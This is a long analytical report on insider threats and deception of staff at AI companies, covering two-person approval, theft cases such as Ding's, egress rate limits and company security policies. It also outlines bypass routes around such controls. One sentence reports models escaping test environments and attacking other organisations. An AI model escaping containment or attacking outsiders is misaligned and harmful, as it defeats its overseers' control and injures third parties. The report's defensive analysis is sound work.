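No public trial shows how much multi-party authorization reduces successful deception at an AI company. The hospital studies measure accidental errors, and Minot is a single incident with no attacker. Google's engineers explain why they use the control but do not report how many false requests it has stopped.

A company could measure part of the effect with the same false requests. If approvers refused 29 independent test requests in a row, the company could rule out a failure rate above 10% with 95% confidence. This would be easier than testing a dozen administrators by phone, because approvers handle requests every day and one more would not stand out.

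To estimate the correlation between approvers' mistakes, the company has to send the same false request to two approvers who cannot see each other's decisions. If each approver wrongly approves 10% of these requests, 100 tests would produce about one double failure if their mistakes were independent, and five or six if the correlation were 0.5. That many tests would usually be enough to tell the two cases apart. The company should vary the story it uses, because 100 tests of the same story would mostly measure how convincing that story was.

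A red team would also have to look for routes that bypass the approver, such as emergency access, an old administrator account or a change to the software that loads the weights. Tests of the approvers alone could give excellent results while one of those routes remained open.

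## Employees who misuse their access or were hired under false identities

Some employees knowingly help an attacker or steal for their own benefit, and a few got the job using someone else's name. These employees may already have the access that an outsider would need a pretext to get.

### Four cases that need different defences

| Case | What the person knows | What helps | What does little |
|---|---|---|---|
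| Deceived employee | Believes the request is genuine | Confirming the request through another channel | Background checks |
| Bribed or coerced employee | Knows the request is wrong | A safe way to report the approach | Call-backs, because the employee will confirm the request |
| Employee with a private motive | Knows, and may have no accomplice | Limits on copying, and review of unusual transfers | A hotline for reporting approaches from outsiders |
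| Hired impostor | Has lied since applying | Checking identity in person before granting access | Security training |

The boundaries are hardest to draw when an employee believes she is helping a legitimate partner. Suppose a man who claims to work for a company that tests AI models asks an engineer for a copy of the weights, and she uploads them to his server. If she believes her employer approved the transfer, she is a deceived employee. A call to the testing company's known number would have exposed the impostor.

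Suppose instead that she knew the transfer needed approval but skipped the process because she thought it was too slow. She still doesn't know she is helping a thief, but she has knowingly misused her access, so she is an insider as well as a victim. A rule requiring her to call the partner may not help, because she is already ignoring the rules, so the storage system has to block the transfer. If the man also paid her a "consulting fee", she may be partly bribed, even if she told herself the work was legitimate.

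Asking whether she would have told her manager is one way to tell these versions apart. Someone who believes a transfer is approved has no reason to hide it, unless the impostor has invented one, such as a confidentiality agreement. The distinction matters when the company decides whether to discipline her.

### Nineteen months at Google

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 as a software engineer and worked on the software that runs its AI data centres. According to the Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Linwei Ding* (2024), he began uploading confidential files to a personal cloud account on 21 May 2022. He uploaded more than 500 files over almost a year. Google discovered the uploads in late December 2023, 19 months after the first.

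Google had many of the usual controls, including two-factor login, logs of file transfers, monitoring of some of the data leaving its network, and analysts who looked for suspicious activity. It also made the secrets that Ding took available only to employees whose jobs involved them, but he was one of those employees. He pasted the contents of the files into a note-taking program on his work laptop and uploaded the notes as new documents, which helped him avoid immediate detection.

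A colleague also scanned Ding's badge at the office while he was in China, which made it look as if he was at work. If the colleague meant this as a small favour, they broke a rule on purpose without knowing what they were helping to hide, much like the engineer who skips an approval to help a partner.

Google noticed when Ding uploaded more files on 2 December 2023. He told an investigator that he had uploaded them to keep a record of his work and had no plans to leave, and on 8 December he signed a statement that he had deleted everything. He did not mention the earlier uploads. He resigned on 26 December, having already booked a one-way ticket to Beijing. Three days later, Google learned that he had presented himself to investors there as the head of his own company. It then locked his laptop, searched his network history and found the earlier uploads.

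The evidence had been in Google's logs from the start. Searching them on 8 December would probably have uncovered it before he resigned, and would have been a better check than a signed statement from the person under investigation.

In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding on 14 counts. The Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage* describes more than 2,000 stolen pages about Google's AI chips, the networks that connect them and the software that coordinates them. The pages covered training infrastructure, not model weights. His lawyer argued at trial that the documents were not legally trade secrets and that prosecutors were turning Google's rules for employees into criminal law, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026).

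The judge threw out the seven espionage convictions in August because prosecutors had not proved that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit China's government. He upheld the seven trade-secret theft convictions, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). On 1 September he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, a $2,500 fine and nearly $190,000 in restitution, Miller reports in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). Ding is appealing, and the State Department has sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

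The judge described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. A more careful thief might never have been caught, given how long this one went unnoticed. Weights would have been harder to take in the same way, because terabytes of numbers are too much data to paste into a note.

### A recorder in an OpenAI meeting room

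In October 2026, federal prosecutors charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer at OpenAI, with using or trying to use a hidden device to record conversations. He has pleaded not guilty, and the details below are allegations. According to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), Alfozan, who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025, allegedly hid a recorder behind a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco on about 28 September. He had no authority to use the room or attend meetings there. OpenAI staff found the recorder on about 30 September, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the television. The FBI arrested him on 9 October.

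According to *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot* (Gioino, 2026), the room had no camera when the recorder was placed there. Cameras elsewhere in the office had filmed Alfozan near the room on ten days in September. After the recorder was found, a new camera in the room filmed him checking behind the television on 5 October. The FBI also says that about six weeks before the recorder appeared, he asked OpenAI's internal AI assistant which rooms hosted important meetings. An alert for such questions would mostly produce false alarms, because most people who ask them are trying to book a room.

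Investigators could not recover any files from the device, so they could not tell whether it had recorded anything. It was reportedly meant to capture conversations about research, products and strategy, which are closer to what RAND calls insights than to weights. Only executives and their assistants could reserve the room, but a booking rule does not stop other people from entering unless the door is also locked to them.

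Alfozan faces a single Wiretap Act charge, for which the maximum sentence is five years. On 24 November, a judge allowed his release on a $1 million bond. His lawyer argued that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or working for Saudi Arabia, and prosecutors replied that the investigation was not complete, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). The trial is due to begin in January 2027, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *交100万美元保释金，戴电子脚镣！OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获释* (2026).

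### Bribes at Tesla and Coinbase

In 2020, a Russian man named Kriuchkov tried to recruit an employee at Tesla's factory in Nevada to install malware on its network. The Department of Justice's *Russian National Arrested for Conspiracy to Introduce Malware* put the offer at $1 million, but an Associated Press report in the Butler Eagle said $500,000. The criminals planned to steal files and demand a ransom for them.

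The employee reported the offer, and the authorities later credited them for doing so, according to the Latin Times. The FBI then obtained recordings of further meetings in which Kriuchkov explained the plan, and arrested him as he tried to leave the country, The Record reported. He pleaded guilty to the conspiracy, according to the Department of Justice's *Russian National Pleads Guilty to Conspiracy to Introduce Malware*. The court sentenced him to ten months and ordered him to pay about $14,825 for the time Tesla had spent on the investigation.

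The US cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase (2025) disclosed in a filing with US regulators that an attacker appeared to have paid several support contractors or employees for customer data and internal documents. The attacker then demanded $20 million to keep the data private. Fortune (2025) reported that Coinbase refused and expected the breach to cost it between $180 million and $400 million.

The stolen data covered less than 1% of Coinbase's users, according to *Coinbase disclosed a data breach after an extortion attempt* (Paganini, 2025). Coinbase had detected improper access by support staff months earlier and dismissed those involved, but they had already passed on data. In December 2025, Bloomberg Law's *Coinbase Says Former Agent Arrested In India Over Exchange Hack* (2025) reported an arrest in India.

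The bribed agents reportedly earned less than $5,000 a year, according to the newsletter writer Molly White, so an attacker could double an agent's annual income for less than $5,000. One refusal and one success are too few to show that higher pay prevents bribery, and Ding was a software engineer at one of the world's richest companies. But an AI company that pays its researchers well may still outsource account recovery to a help desk whose agents earn very little.

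Coinbase learned the full extent of the theft partly because the attacker demanded money. A government that bribed someone for model weights would want to keep the theft secret, so the company would have to detect it without such a demand.

### Hired under a false name

North Korea has placed many IT workers in remote jobs at foreign companies under stolen or borrowed identities, mainly to earn money for the government. In July 2025, a US court sentenced Christina Chapman of Arizona to eight and a half years in prison for helping such workers. According to the Justice Department, the scheme used the stolen identities of 68 Americans, involved more than 300 US companies and earned over $17 million. Chapman kept the companies' laptops at her home so the workers appeared to be in the United States.

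KnowBe4, a company that sells security training, reported in July 2024 that it had hired one of these workers as a software engineer for its internal AI team. The applicant passed four video interviews and a background check, which found nothing wrong because the stolen identity belonged to a real person with a clean record. As soon as the laptop arrived, the worker began loading malicious software. KnowBe4's security team noticed and isolated the laptop within about 25 minutes, and the company said it lost no data.

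AI companies face such applicants too. In the filing for its 2026 stock-market listing, Anthropic disclosed that it had been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expected this to continue (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). Companies also list hypothetical risks in these filings, but Anthropic was describing something that had already happened. The disclosure does not specify how many people applied, who sent them or whether Anthropic hired any of them. Anthropic also warned in the filing that state-backed groups and competitors could pressure employees after they join.

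New employees usually start with little access, so an impostor who gets hired does not automatically control access to model weights or compute. The company can verify employees' identities again before giving them more access. An impostor who has worked remotely for a year without causing trouble may seem trustworthy, so the second check should test identity rather than reputation.

### What past cases can establish

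Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan's *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014) draws ten lessons from failures at nuclear sites and elsewhere. They found that organisations tend to assume that serious insider problems happen only to others, to trust background checks too much and to overlook warning signs. One of their examples is Leonid Smirnov, a long-serving employee of a Russian nuclear facility, who stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in 1992 by taking amounts small enough to pass as normal losses.

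Another of their lessons is that insiders may conspire. Two of Indira Gandhi's bodyguards killed her in 1984. Requiring a second person's approval can stop a single dishonest engineer, but not if the approver is working with them.

Bunn and Sagan chose these cases for what had gone wrong, so the cases can disprove a claim that something never happens but are no basis for estimating how often it does. Their guide to worst practices leaves out nuclear sites that relied on background checks and never had a theft.

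Since 2001, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute have collected well over a thousand insider incidents, largely from court records and news reports, and looked for patterns. They found, for example, that many employees who stole intellectual property did so within about a month of resigning. Ding's December upload fits this pattern, but his first upload came 19 months before he resigned.

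The collection consists mostly of people who got caught, which can distort the patterns. Suppose half of all thieves copy files in their last month and half copy them earlier. If companies watch departing staff closely, they might catch 80% of the first group and only 10% of the second. Late copying would then account for 89% of known cases but only half of thefts. A company that then watched departing staff even more closely would skew its own records further.

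Studies of known thieves also lack a comparison group. They can show how many thieves had complained about their employer, but not how many employees complained and stole nothing. Without that second number, a company cannot tell whether a complaint is a useful warning or an ordinary part of working life.

### Why screening for thieves produces false alarms

When thieves are rare, even a reliable warning sign can flag mostly honest people. Suppose five of an AI company's 5,000 employees would steal the model weights. A screening tool that flags 80% of thieves and 2% of honest employees would catch four of the thieves, miss the fifth, and flag about 100 honest employees. Only about 4% of the people flagged would be thieves.

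In general, if a share *b* of staff are thieves, the tool flags a share *s* of them, and it wrongly flags a share *f* of everyone else, then the share of flagged people who are thieves is

*bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

The US National Research Council made a similar calculation in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), using a hypothetical group of 10,000 employees that included ten spies. If a lie-detector test were sensitive enough to catch eight of the spies, almost 1,600 innocent employees would also fail it.

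A company can improve the result by using a second screen or by looking for a more specific act:

| Check | Thieves flagged | Honest staff flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One general screen | 4 of 5 | 100 | 4% |
| Two independent screens, both positive | About 3 of 5 | 2 | 62% |
| Alert for sending weights to a personal account | 2 of 5 | Fewer than 1 | 80% |

The second row assumes that an honest person who fails one screen is no more likely than anyone else to fail the other, which would not be true of two questionnaires about money troubles. The last row assumes that 40% of thieves would trigger the alert but only one honest employee in 10,000 would. This alert would miss more thieves than the general screen, but investigators could take each alert seriously. With the general screen, they would soon get used to finding nothing, as the analysts did at the government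 organisation CISA tested.

The one-in-1,000 figure is invented, because nobody knows the real rate. If it is lower, general screening looks even worse.

Screening is more useful for checking applicants' identities, since impostors may be far more common among remote applicants than thieves are among staff. If one applicant in 100 is an impostor, and a check flags 90% of impostors and 2% of genuine applicants, then about 31% of the people it flags are impostors. A false alarm also does much less harm, because the company can ask a genuine applicant to show a passport in person, whereas an employee wrongly suspected of espionage may lose access, a promotion or a career.

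### Choosing among the defences

No trial has compared vetting, narrow access, monitoring and reporting at AI companies, so the choice among them rests on cases and reasoning. On that evidence, narrowing access deserves the most effort, because it limits what an employee who is deceived, bribed, greedy or hired under a false identity can take, and nobody has to predict who that will be. DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026) report in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem* that researchers also called for tighter controls on employees' access to sensitive information.

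Ding's case shows the limit of that approach, because his work required the documents he stole. Engineers have to read a design document to use it, but they can usually run or test a model without being able to copy its weights. A company can therefore remove that ability from nearly everyone without stopping their work.

Monitoring has a mixed record. Google and Coinbase both detected misuse, but only after data had left the company. When the data is customer records or chip designs, late detection still helps a company warn its customers or go to court. It helps less with weights, because the company cannot recall them. Monitoring is most valuable when an alert pauses a large transfer until someone reviews it, and when investigators who find one suspicious transfer search the person's whole history.

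Easy reporting stopped the attack on Tesla, and it costs very little. The earlier formula, which assumes that the first report ends the campaign, shows roughly how much it could help. Suppose 2% of support agents would take a bribe, 5% would report the offer, and the rest would refuse and say nothing. The attacker then has a 29% chance of recruiting someone. If 50% would report it, the chance falls to about 4%. These percentages are invented, since nobody counts bribes that employees quietly turn down, but they suggest that a company gains a lot by persuading honest employees to report bribe offers.

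An employee who is being blackmailed needs stronger reassurance than one who has turned down a bribe. If reporting a threat means losing their job, the employee may decide that giving in is safer. The company could promise paid leave, legal help and a return to work to anyone who reports pressure before giving in to it. It may still have to suspend the person's access for a while, but it can truthfully describe the suspension as protection.

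Vetting has the narrowest use. A careful identity check can stop an impostor if someone compares the new employee with the documents in person, but it does little to predict what a genuine applicant will do later. Ding started copying files after three years at Google, so no check in 2019 could have detected the theft, which he may not yet have considered.

### The cost of suspicion

Critics of strict insider programmes say that surveillance and suspicion of foreigners drive away the people an AI company most needs. Some evidence for this comes from universities. Between 2018 and 2022, the US Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a programme against economic espionage under which it prosecuted several academics. Xie, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Caught in the Crossfire*, surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at US universities, and 72% said they did not feel safe as academic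 researchers. Worried people may have been more willing to answer, and prosecution is more frightening than an employer's monitoring software. Still, a company that recruits from the same group has reason to take the result seriously.

Nationality is also a poor way to find thieves. Suppose 1,500 of the 5,000 employees come from countries that worry the company, and all five thieves are among them. Even then, 299 out of every 300 people under suspicion are innocent. If the company suspects only these employees, it will also miss any thief who comes from somewhere else.

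The two criminal cases give reason for caution about assuming that thieves are helping foreign governments, though a company does not need to know whom a thief works for to stop the copying. When prosecutors announced the charge against Alfozan, the director of national intelligence spoke of protecting American technology from "foreign threats". Six weeks later, the judge who granted bail said, "There is no spy story that we’re talking about right now", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. Prosecutors may yet find more about Alfozan. In Ding's case, the judge found enough evidence of theft but not of intent to help a foreign government.

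Some governments do pressure their citizens abroad, often through relatives at home, and defenders of closer scrutiny are right that a company would be naive to ignore this. But treating everyone from those countries as a suspect could make the danger worse. The employees a foreign government is most likely to approach are also the ones who can warn the company about it, and they are less likely to do so if they expect the warning to count against them.

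A company can avoid much of this problem by applying the same limits to everyone who works near the weights, regardless of nationality, and by monitoring the systems that hold the weights rather than employees' private lives. Some researchers will still dislike asking permission to use files they helped create, and a few may leave for a competitor with looser rules. The company can reduce the irritation by explaining exactly what it records and who can see the records.

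## What AI companies have adopted and what outsiders can check

Several AI companies say they already use security keys, two-person approval and other controls that make staff harder to exploit. These statements don't provide assurance, which is evidence that the controls work. If a company announces that nobody can open its model weights without a colleague's approval, outsiders still don't know whether an old administrator account bypasses the rule or whether approvers read the requests. The company could provide assurance by publishing how often approvers accepted false requests in a test.

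Security certificates provide some assurance, because an outside auditor has examined the company's controls. But the public usually sees only the certificate, which doesn't show how often a help-desk agent would believe an impostor.

### Anthropic's controls on weights

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter set of protections called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. The security half of the standard aims to stop most attackers from stealing model weights. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes more than 100 new controls, including several that would limit the damage from a deceived employee:

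- Two-party control: Anthropic now enforces the approval rule for weights that it recommended in 2023, and the employee must also log in with a physical security key.
- Hardware keys: Anthropic also uses them for logins to its other systems.
- Software allowlists: company devices run only approved programs, so an employee who opens a malicious attachment is less likely to start an attack.
- Limits on outgoing data: Anthropic restricts how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights.

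Anthropic also said that it used outside auditors and penetration testers, and that an early audit had led to important suggestions for improving the design. It did not publish the penetration testers' results or say whether the testers had tried to deceive staff. It was still working on "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls". Each exception is a possible way around the second approver, so outsiders would learn more from the number of exceptions than from the number of controls.

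In non-binding plans from October 2024, Anthropic proposed simulated attacks by insiders and physical red-teaming, in which testers try to get into its buildings (Anthropic, 2026). The results would help show how gatekeepers such as its receptionists and guards respond to a pretext.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to get a key for using Anthropic's models. They used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. Anthropic learned of this only when an outsider alerted it in April 2026, after the route had been open for several weeks. It then contained the problem within 90 minutes. The contractors took no weights, so the incident does not show that the controls on weights failed.

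### How a data-rate limit buys time

An attacker who deceives both an engineer and her approver may be able to open the weight files, but still has to move them out. If the files contain *W* bytes and the limit is *r* bits per second, copying them takes at least

8*W* / *r* seconds.

The table applies this to one terabyte of weights and assumes, purely for illustration, that the security team has a 20% chance of noticing the transfer each day it continues.

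| Limit on outgoing data | Time to copy one terabyte | Chance that nobody notices in time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | Almost 100% |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 81% |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 13% |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | Close to zero |

A strict limit gives the company time to discover that an impostor deceived its staff, but a thief nobody notices will eventually finish even at the slowest rate.

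Attackers can also shorten the transfer by compressing the weights to a quarter of their size, though this may reduce the model's quality. At 10 megabits per second, the transfer then takes 2.3 days, and the chance that nobody notices rises from 13% to 60%. If the limit applies separately to each of ten machines, an attacker who controls all ten can copy the files ten times as fast, so the company has to limit the total rate across all machines.

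The limit also creates new gatekeepers. Anthropic has to send weights to the data centres that run Claude, so some routes must allow large transfers. An attacker could try to deceive whoever controls those routes or can raise the limit. Someone who carries the weights out on a storage drive bypasses the limit. The limit does little to protect research secrets, since a one-megabyte document takes less than a second to send at 10 megabits per second.

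Anthropic called its limits "preliminary" in 2025 and expected to lower them until undetected theft became very difficult. It did not publish the actual rate, so outsiders can't calculate how long the limits would delay a theft.

### Which insiders the standard covered

Anthropic narrowed the standard's coverage of insiders in the same month that it adopted these controls. The previous version of its policy had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which took effect on 14 May, excluded all insiders working for a state and all "sophisticated" insiders.

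In this policy, "sophisticated" describes an insider's access, not their skill. A sophisticated insider has access to systems that process model weights or can request it temporarily, while a basic insider has no access. A skilled thief in the finance department is therefore a basic insider, and an engineer who can request access is a sophisticated one even if she has little skill at theft. Excluding sophisticated insiders left out many of the gatekeepers who matter most.

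Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives the reasons for the change. The standard mainly addressed the danger that many people might use an unguarded model to make weapons. Anthropic thought that these people were more likely to get around the model's safeguards than to steal its weights, and that the few employees capable of theft did not significantly affect the risk. But a single thief who posted the weights online could give many people an unguarded model. Meta's language model spread this way after it leaked in 2023.

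An employee deceived by a criminal is a different case, because the standard still covered criminal groups and corporate spies. Anthropic also listed phishing and the coercion of employees among the attacks it had considered. But the standard excluded state-sponsored groups that specifically targeted Anthropic, so the same false call to a help desk could fall inside or outside it depending on who was behind the call. The help desk agent would have no way of knowing, so in practice the agent's checks and the second approval would apply to both callers.

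Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3.4, which took effect in July, has no equivalent list of which attackers are in and out of scope. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. It also recommends that, once AI can automate AI research, all leading developers show that "even malicious employees", including those with the most access, could not use that access to help cause a catastrophe. The necessary controls would apply to everyone up to the chief executive. The recommendation is much stricter than the 2025 standard, but Anthropic says it cannot commit to following it alone.

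Anthropic's own plans are more limited. In the October 2026 update to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, it aimed to have central records of all critical AI development by January 2027 and to use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by employees or AI systems. It also added goals for physical security at data centres because it is building its own. It had built prototypes of isolated computing environments, mainly to measure how much they would slow work down, but had put less effort into the physical security they would need. Anthropic describes the roadmap as public goals on which it will grade itself, not as firm commitments.

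### Warnings inside OpenAI

OpenAI tightened access in 2025. In July, the Financial Times reported that the company had restricted which employees could discuss sensitive projects, introduced fingerprint checks for some rooms, moved some technology to offline computers and blocked outgoing internet connections unless someone approved them. These measures would limit what a deceived employee could reveal or send out, but describing them doesn't show that they work.

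In November 2026, Reuters reported that employees had been warning OpenAI's leaders and board about weak security since before ChatGPT launched in 2022. The report, carried by AsiaOne as *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), cites five people familiar with the matter. Some employees had concluded that managers cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security. The sources described a single large store of code in which anyone with access could see technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. An attacker seeking those details could therefore have tried to deceive any employee with access. The store's size once gave it some protection, but AI can now search it quickly.

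OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and governments. It said that much of its most sensitive work is in separate stores with strict access controls, and that the main store does not contain model weights. A spokesperson, Elana Widmann, said the company's recent actions showed the security programme "doing its job".

Reuters' sources are anonymous, and some of what they described may have changed. Even if their accounts are accurate, they are stronger evidence about the secrecy of research than about the security of the weights. OpenAI's reply is also hard to assess, because reassigning engineers to security shows effort but not whether an impostor could still get in.

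According to an earlier article in The Straits Times, *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), which republished a New York Times investigation, two employees told executives that the company was not testing its models securely. The executives replied that testing had to move quickly so that the models could be released on time. Some models later escaped their test environments and attacked other organisations. OpenAI also initially dismissed security flaws that independent researchers had found. These events show why an internal test may achieve little if the people who receive the results also have a release date to meet, although none of them was a test of gatekeepers.

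OpenAI has since sought more outside help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (2026) reports that a quarter of its product engineers took part in an intensive effort to find and fix weaknesses. Researchers from the company Cathedral Systems will join the next such effort. OpenAI also told Reuters that it now regularly reviews the security of its internal tools.

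OpenAI also pays outsiders for finding flaws. In *Security on the path to AGI*, it announced an increase in its maximum reward from $20,000 to $100,000, and in November 2026 it announced a further increase for critical findings. Such schemes normally forbid participants to deceive employees, so larger rewards produce more evidence about software than about the people who control access. OpenAI has also hired the security firm SpecterOps to simulate attacks on its corporate, cloud and production systems. That work could include deceiving staff, but OpenAI's announcement of it gave no results.

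### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommends protections based on RAND's security levels, with higher levels for models that could automate AI research. Outsiders know an unusual amount about Google's controls, partly because its engineers have described them in detail. The indictment of Linwei Ding, the engineer who copied Google's AI secrets, also revealed some weaknesses in those controls.

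Under its February 2025 framework, Meta would restrict access to a model in its highest risk category to a small number of experts. Meta promises to protect such a model against theft as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable, which leaves Meta to decide how much protection is worth paying for. Meta has also published the weights of many of its models, so attackers don't need to deceive anyone to get those.

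In its August 2025 framework, xAI said its security was sufficient to stop a motivated attacker without state backing from stealing critical information about its models. The framework did not include test results to support this claim.

The commentary *Closing the AI Security Gap* places leading AI companies at roughly RAND's level 3, which is not enough to stop the most capable states. That may be right for their technical controls, but there is almost no public evidence to confirm or refute it for gatekeepers.

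### Personnel measures and missing results

The table sets the main kinds of personnel measure in RAND's levels beside what companies have said publicly.

| Measure | Public claim | What outsiders cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| Few people with access to weights | Anthropic limits access by role, and OpenAI says it strictly controls sensitive work | How many people have access, and how many others can grant or restore it |
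| A second person's approval | Anthropic requires it for weights | How often approvers accept a false request |
| Strong login | Anthropic requires hardware keys | What its help desk accepts from a caller who has lost one |
| Background checks | Companies that signed the EU's code of practice have agreed to them | Whether anyone compares new employees with their documents in person |
| Training and an insider-threat programme | Anthropic planned both in 2024 | How many employees would report a bribe or a suspicious call |
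| Red-teaming by outsiders | Anthropic and OpenAI both use it | Whether the testers may deceive staff, and how often they succeed |

None of the company documents described here gives a failure rate or a reporting rate for staff. The companies may have good results that they keep private, so the missing rates are not evidence that their gatekeepers are weak. But outsiders cannot tell whether a company has tested its help desk many times or not at all.

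### Staff at cloud providers

AI companies run many of their models on cloud providers' computers, so some of the people who control access work for those providers. Under ASL-3, Anthropic requires these partners to have equivalent controls, including multi-factor login, protection against insiders, penetration testing and approval of access.

In November 2025, Oliver Habryka argued on the online forum LessWrong that Anthropic was probably breaking its own policy, which promised protection against corporate espionage teams. Amazon and Google stored Claude's weights in many of their data centres, and Microsoft was about to host them too. Habryka reasoned that if a senior executive at one of these companies ordered a theft, its staff could alter access records, reach the machines and extract the weights. He estimated about a 6% chance that any of the three would consider an attempt worth the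 risk within a year. But he pointed out that the policy made no exception for attackers who had little reason to try.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of information security, replied that ASL-3 protections covered every environment where its models ran, including cloud providers' environments, but said he could not discuss specific partnerships. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, argued that the policy did not cover Habryka's scenario because the May 2025 change had excluded sophisticated insiders. He said people at a partner company could count as insiders too, and he doubted that executives at these companies would approve such a theft.

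Habryka objected that almost everyone he had asked understood "insider" to mean someone who worked for Anthropic. He estimated that the exclusion would cover 2,000 to 3,000 people on the broader reading, instead of 50 to 100. Karnofsky thought it covered far fewer people outside Anthropic, because he had in mind only those with authorised access to the weights. He said he did not know why the policy's definition instead referred to access to "systems that process model weights".

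Under Karnofsky's clarification, a data-centre manager who has no authorised access to the weights is not a sophisticated insider, so the exclusion does not apply. Anthropic would then have to show that such a manager could not extract the weights. Karnofsky guessed that extracting them would be quite difficult for the manager, but he was not confident.

On that point, another commenter cited Amazon's Nitro computing system, which is designed so that even Amazon's most privileged staff cannot read customers' data. NCC Group, an outside security firm, reviewed the system and found "no gaps" that would undermine this claim. Habryka answered that people with unlimited physical access to a machine have often found ways around such protections, and that Anthropic's paper on the subject recommended measures that data centres had not yet generally adopted.

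The review is better assurance than anything the AI companies have published about their staff, because an independent firm examined a specific claim and its conclusion is public. It is also reassuring about ordinary pretexts, because deceiving a support agent doesn't directly expose the weights if the agent can't read them. The review is less informative about a technician who lets an impostor spend hours alone with a machine, and it doesn't cover Google's or Microsoft's data centres.

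Habryka had the better argument about the policy's wording, since few readers would guess that "insider" included another company's executives. The exchange could not settle whether the weights were actually at risk, because Anthropic kept the details of its partnerships private. Karnofsky said he would push for the next version to be clearer. Version 3.4 no longer contains the disputed definition, but does not explain how Anthropic treats a cloud provider's staff.

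### What the EU code and California law require

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect those models adequately against cyberattacks. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, lets companies show that they comply. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

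The code requires signatories to plan for insider threats, train staff to recognise and report them, and check the backgrounds of employees and contractors who could gain access to unreleased weights. This group includes the people Anthropic left out of its 2025 standard. The code also calls for independent security reviews, red-teaming and periodic tests of employees' integrity, which could include a simulated bribe. A company can use other measures that achieve the same aims.

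Signatories send their safety frameworks and reports to the EU's AI Office, while the public may see only summaries. If the Office asks for test results, it could learn much more than outsiders about how staff perform. A published framework is weak assurance on its own, because a company can write one without testing anything. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), from the research organisation METR, is a template that any developer may copy and fill in.

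California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on disclosure. Large developers must publish and follow a framework that describes how they protect unreleased weights from people inside and outside the company. They must also describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against those risks. The law does not require an outside test of staff, and companies may remove details that would endanger security if published.

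The law requires developers to report the theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. If an impostor got the weights through a help desk and kept them secret, the company might not have to report the theft under this law, although other laws could require it to. Anthropic (2026) has proposed that future legislation count any unauthorised removal of a covered model's weights as a critical safety incident, even if no one is hurt.

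### Whether to publish test results

Publishing results would let customers, regulators and governments compare a company's claims with its performance, and would make a bad result harder for managers to ignore. The main objection is that publication could help attackers. Anthropic removes some details from its public roadmap for this reason.

Suppose impostors who call the help desks of five AI companies succeed 2%, 5%, 10%, 10% and 30% of the time. An attacker who picks a company at random has an 11.4% chance of success on the first call. If each company's rate is public, the attacker can call the weakest and succeed 30% of the time. But if the weakest company improves its procedure and cuts its rate to 5% before the rates are published, the attacker's best chance is 10%, which is lower than the 11.4% chance from picking at random before the fix. The company should therefore fix the weakness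 and test again before anyone publishes the rates.

Publishing how the testers succeeded would be much riskier than publishing how often they succeeded. An attacker could use a description of the pretext as instructions, but would learn little more from a 5% success rate than from making a few calls. Rates can still harm employees, because if a company reports that two of its 12 cluster administrators failed, their colleagues may work out who they were.

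An independent tester could avoid most of these problems by combining results from several companies. Suppose the tester makes 60 calls to each of five help desks, and the help desks fail on 15 of the 300 calls. The combined failure rate is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 8%. A single company with three failures in 60 calls would have the same rate, but its interval would be about 1% to 14%. The combined figure is more precise and does not identify the weakest company. But customers can't use it to decide which company to trust, so the tester should also give each company's own results to its board and to its regulator, if it has one.

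The public summary could include:

- the number of people tested and their general role, such as help-desk agents
- the failure rate, the reporting rate and the margin of error
- how often staff completed the required identity check
- how difficult the pretexts were, on a scale that stays the same each year
- whether the companies had fixed the weaknesses and passed a second test

It would leave out the pretexts, the names of employees and any step that still fails. The tester should choose the difficulty, because companies could otherwise improve their figures by choosing easy calls. British regulators similarly publish the general lessons of their CBEST tests without naming the financial firms.

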